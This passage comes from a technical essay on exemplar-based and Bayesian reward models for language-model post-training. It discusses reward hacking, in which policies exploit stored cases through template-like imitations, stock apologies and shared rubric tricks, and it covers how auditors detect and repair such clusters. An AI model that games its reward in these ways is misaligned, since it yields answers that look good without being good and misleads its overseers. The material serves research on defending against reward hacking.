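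This caution also penalizes good answers that are new. Suppose the drifting answer is excellent, and reviewers would have rated it +2.0. The third rule still gives it −0.45, the same score as nonsense at that distance and well below the 0.43 it gives a mediocre but familiar answer. The policy would learn to repeat the kinds of answers that reviewers had already approved. That might be acceptable for advice about missed tablets, but it would be a serious drawback for a system meant to find new proofs or experiments.

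A scorer could instead abstain on unfamiliar answers, leaving them out of training. Good new answers would then not be penalized, but neither would bad ones. Yang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes below-average answers less likely. Training doesn't make an unscored bad answer less likely in this way, so it has an advantage over a bad answer that is scored.

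Having people judge unfamiliar answers solves both problems but takes a lot of time. If 100,000 out of a million answers were unfamiliar and each took three minutes to judge, reviewers would need 5,000 hours. Their verdicts would become new cases, so the workload should shrink unless the policy kept producing unfamiliar kinds of answers.

### Penalties for uncertainty without exemplars

Developers of ordinary reward models have no case store from which to measure distance, so they estimate uncertainty in other ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a common choice. A developer trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. One simple rule is

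score = average − c × standard deviation

Suppose three reward models score one answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and another 0.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. If we subtract c times the standard deviation from each average, with c set to 1, the scores become 1.84 for the first answer and 1.03 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the same data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Training and running several large models also takes a lot of compute. A nearest-neighbour scorer gives a comparable warning with little extra computation, using the distance to its cases and the spread of their verdicts, though it too misses some errors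 if the encoder is biased.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, take another approach. Their model, BNRM, first describes a response by a set of learned factors, then computes

score = sum of (strength of factor i in the response) × (overall weight of factor i)

Neither number can be negative, so a factor can only add to the score. A fault therefore lowers a response's score only by weakening the factors that raise it. Training pushes most of the numbers towards zero. BNRM is "Bayesian" because it learns a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single value.

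Pushing factors towards zero seems to remove some shortcuts. On the hard items in RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. In a best-of-N test, the ordinary model diverged from a reference reward model as selection grew stronger, while BNRM continued to agree with it.

The evidence from trained policies is more mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter policies with BNRM and tested them on eight standard benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the averages they give for the untrained policies don't match the individual scores. When the averages are recalculated from those scores, one policy improves from 67.5 to 75.0 and the other only from 62.1 to 62.3. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks, one of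 reading comprehension and one of trivia.

Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its untrained version. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the untrained version's in 31%, and the rest were ties. This suggests a real improvement, but the comparison did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

BNRM is partly interpretable. GPT-5 described the model's most heavily weighted factors based on responses associated with them. But an auditor who disagrees with a score has no stored verdict to challenge and must rely on those descriptions.

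### Corrupted entries in the case store

One mislabelled preference pair among 50,000 usually has little effect on an ordinary reward model, because its influence mixes with that of the other pairs. A mislabelled exemplar has a large effect on the few outputs close to it and none on the rest. Training makes these errors more harmful because it steers the policy towards outputs whose reward was raised by mistake.

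Suppose verdicts are 0 or 1, reviewers get 10% of them wrong at random, and a scorer averages the verdicts of five equally similar neighbours. In a part of the store where every answer is bad, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three of the five were wrongly approved, which gives a score of 0.6 or more. A small random sample could easily miss such an error. But if the store covers 1,000 separate kinds of bad answer, about nine of them will score that high, and a policy has many thousands of attempts to find one.

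With 15 neighbours, the chance that at least 60% of the approvals are mistaken falls to about three in a million. Using more neighbours therefore protects well against random errors, but gives the auditor a longer list to read. It doesn't help if all the reviewers missed the same error, and it gives limited protection against someone who can add many copies of a favourable case.

The policy's own outputs can also corrupt the store. A developer might save work by adding high-scoring outputs as new cases, with the scorer's estimate in place of a human verdict. An answer that was far from every real case but scored 0.74 would then become a case with a verdict of 0.74. The next answer like it would have a very close neighbour, so any penalty for distance would disappear. Any such penalty should therefore measure distance only to cases with human verdicts.

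Evidence on corrupted labels comes from systems without exemplars. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led a prompt-rewriting system to remove correct compliance rules. Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 preference pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. BNRM trained with 40% of the labels wrong performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% wrong. These were random errors in training data, so the results don't show how either model would perform under deliberate tampering.

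### Whether the ceiling on an average makes it safe

Averaging has an advantage over an ordinary reward model, whose score has no upper limit. A weighted average of verdicts can't exceed the highest verdict in the store, however strange the output.

A similarity-weighted average of verdicts is certain to stay at or below the highest verdict only if no similarity is negative, and cosine similarity can be negative. Suppose one case has a verdict of +2.0 and a similarity of 0.5, and another has a verdict of −1.0 and a similarity of −0.3. The average is then (1.0 + 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), or 6.5, more than three times the highest verdict. The developer can prevent this by treating negative similarities as zero. Prototype scorers that add up weighted similarities have a different ceiling, which depends on the weights and can be far above the value of any one case.

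Where the ceiling holds, it makes the KL penalty more dependable. If verdicts run from 0 to 1, the ideal policy's odds of giving one answer rather than another can be at most e^(1/β) times the starting policy's odds, or about 22,000 times when β is 0.1. This protects against very rare bad answers, but much less against more common ones. With β at 0.1, an answer that the starting policy gave once in a million times could reach a probability of at most about 2%, while one that it gave once in a thousand times could reach 96%.

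A reward with a maximum can still be over-optimized below that maximum. Yang and colleagues' reward could not exceed 100%. Late in training, it averaged 98.0% on the medical training questions, while the quality of answers to separate questions declined.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) helps explain why a ceiling isn't enough by showing that a reward's accuracy matters most on the best answers. It compares different kinds of reward error as the policy moves away from its starting point. When the reward ranked the best answers in reverse order, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed. The policy came close to the best achievable result when the reward ranked the top 10% of answers correctly, even though it misjudged most of the others.

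An average of stored verdicts is a weak training reward because it can't distinguish an answer that improves on the stored examples from one that only resembles them. If an answer's five neighbours all have a verdict of +2.0, it scores 2.0 in either case. A policy therefore gets no extra reward for surpassing the best example in the store, and a skilful imitation gets the same reward as the original.

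### Whether auditors can see and repair a suspicious cluster

Another argument for exemplars is that a policy exploiting one case will produce a cluster of outputs around it, which an auditor can find and fix. The first part of this argument has some support. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. When the researchers compared the hidden states of eight over-optimized responses with those of eight normal ones, the two groups looked clearly different. Yang and colleagues found that their policy's answers became less varied and more like templates late in training.

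An auditor could record how often each case is the nearest one to the model's outputs. If a case's share rose from 0.2% of outputs to 15% during training, someone should read a sample of those outputs. A high share isn't proof of reward hacking, because a policy that has properly learned to refuse dangerous requests will also produce many outputs whose nearest case is an approved refusal.

Some hacks would not produce a visible cluster. Apologies and tidy summaries can go into answers on any subject, so the outputs that use them might spread over thousands of cases and raise each one's share only slightly. Yang and colleagues note that criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so one trick raises the reward on many prompts. To catch such hacks, the auditor would have to track features such as length and stock phrases across the whole run, as well as the use of individual cases.

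Reviewers can repair a cluster by adding rejected examples to the store, and the effect on later scores is simple to calculate. Suppose the answers with a score of 0.74 turn out to be empty imitations of case A. Case A's verdict is correct, so reviewers leave it unchanged and add two of the imitations to the store with verdicts of −1.5. The next imitation has a similarity of 0.97 to both. Its three nearest cases are now those two and A, so its score is (−1.455 − 1.455 + 1.8) / 2.84, or −0.39.

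But the repair works only for differences that the encoder already represents. A good answer close to case A may be just as close to the rejected imitations, in which case its score falls by the same amount. If the encoder puts real and fake answers in the same place, changing the verdicts can't separate them, and the developer has to retrain the encoder.

The policy may also find another weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research by Wolf and colleagues on repeatedly retraining an ordinary reward model with new human feedback. This slowed over-optimization, but each round brought a smaller gain. Adding cases is quicker than retraining, but its gains could easily shrink in the same way.

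Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require finding each hack. At every training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that no single criterion could reward the same trick every time. When they left out half, the average score from the stronger judge late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Quality still fell after its peak, but the drop was smaller.

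A developer could try the same with a case store by hiding a random half of the cases at each step and scoring all answers to the same prompt against the same half. Near-copies would need to be hidden together, because if three copies are each hidden separately with a 50% chance, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains to reward the trick. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with overlapping criteria and found that dropping them as a group improved their results further.

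### Policies trained on exemplar-based rewards

In the work closest to a direct test, Dong and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with a plain nearest-neighbour reward, and the arms never completed their tasks. The researchers fixed this with a rule for when each stored moment applied, without changing the stored cases.

Experiments with language models are less informative. The Proto-RM study rated summaries only from finished policies, so the ratings can't show whether quality had peaked earlier. Proto-RM's prototypes are also not real responses. ALEC never trains the policy on its stored scores.

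These experiments do not show how a language model would behave if a developer trained it at length against readable responses with fixed human verdicts. It might over-optimize later than usual because the reward has a ceiling, or sooner because a few cases determine each score. Whether penalizing answers for their distance from the nearest cases would prevent more bad answers than good ones is also untested. Yang and colleagues' procedure would suit such an experiment. A stronger judge would grade the policy's answers every 20 steps, and people would check a sample of the grades. The developer would record how far the answers were from their nearest cases and which cases were used most often to score them.
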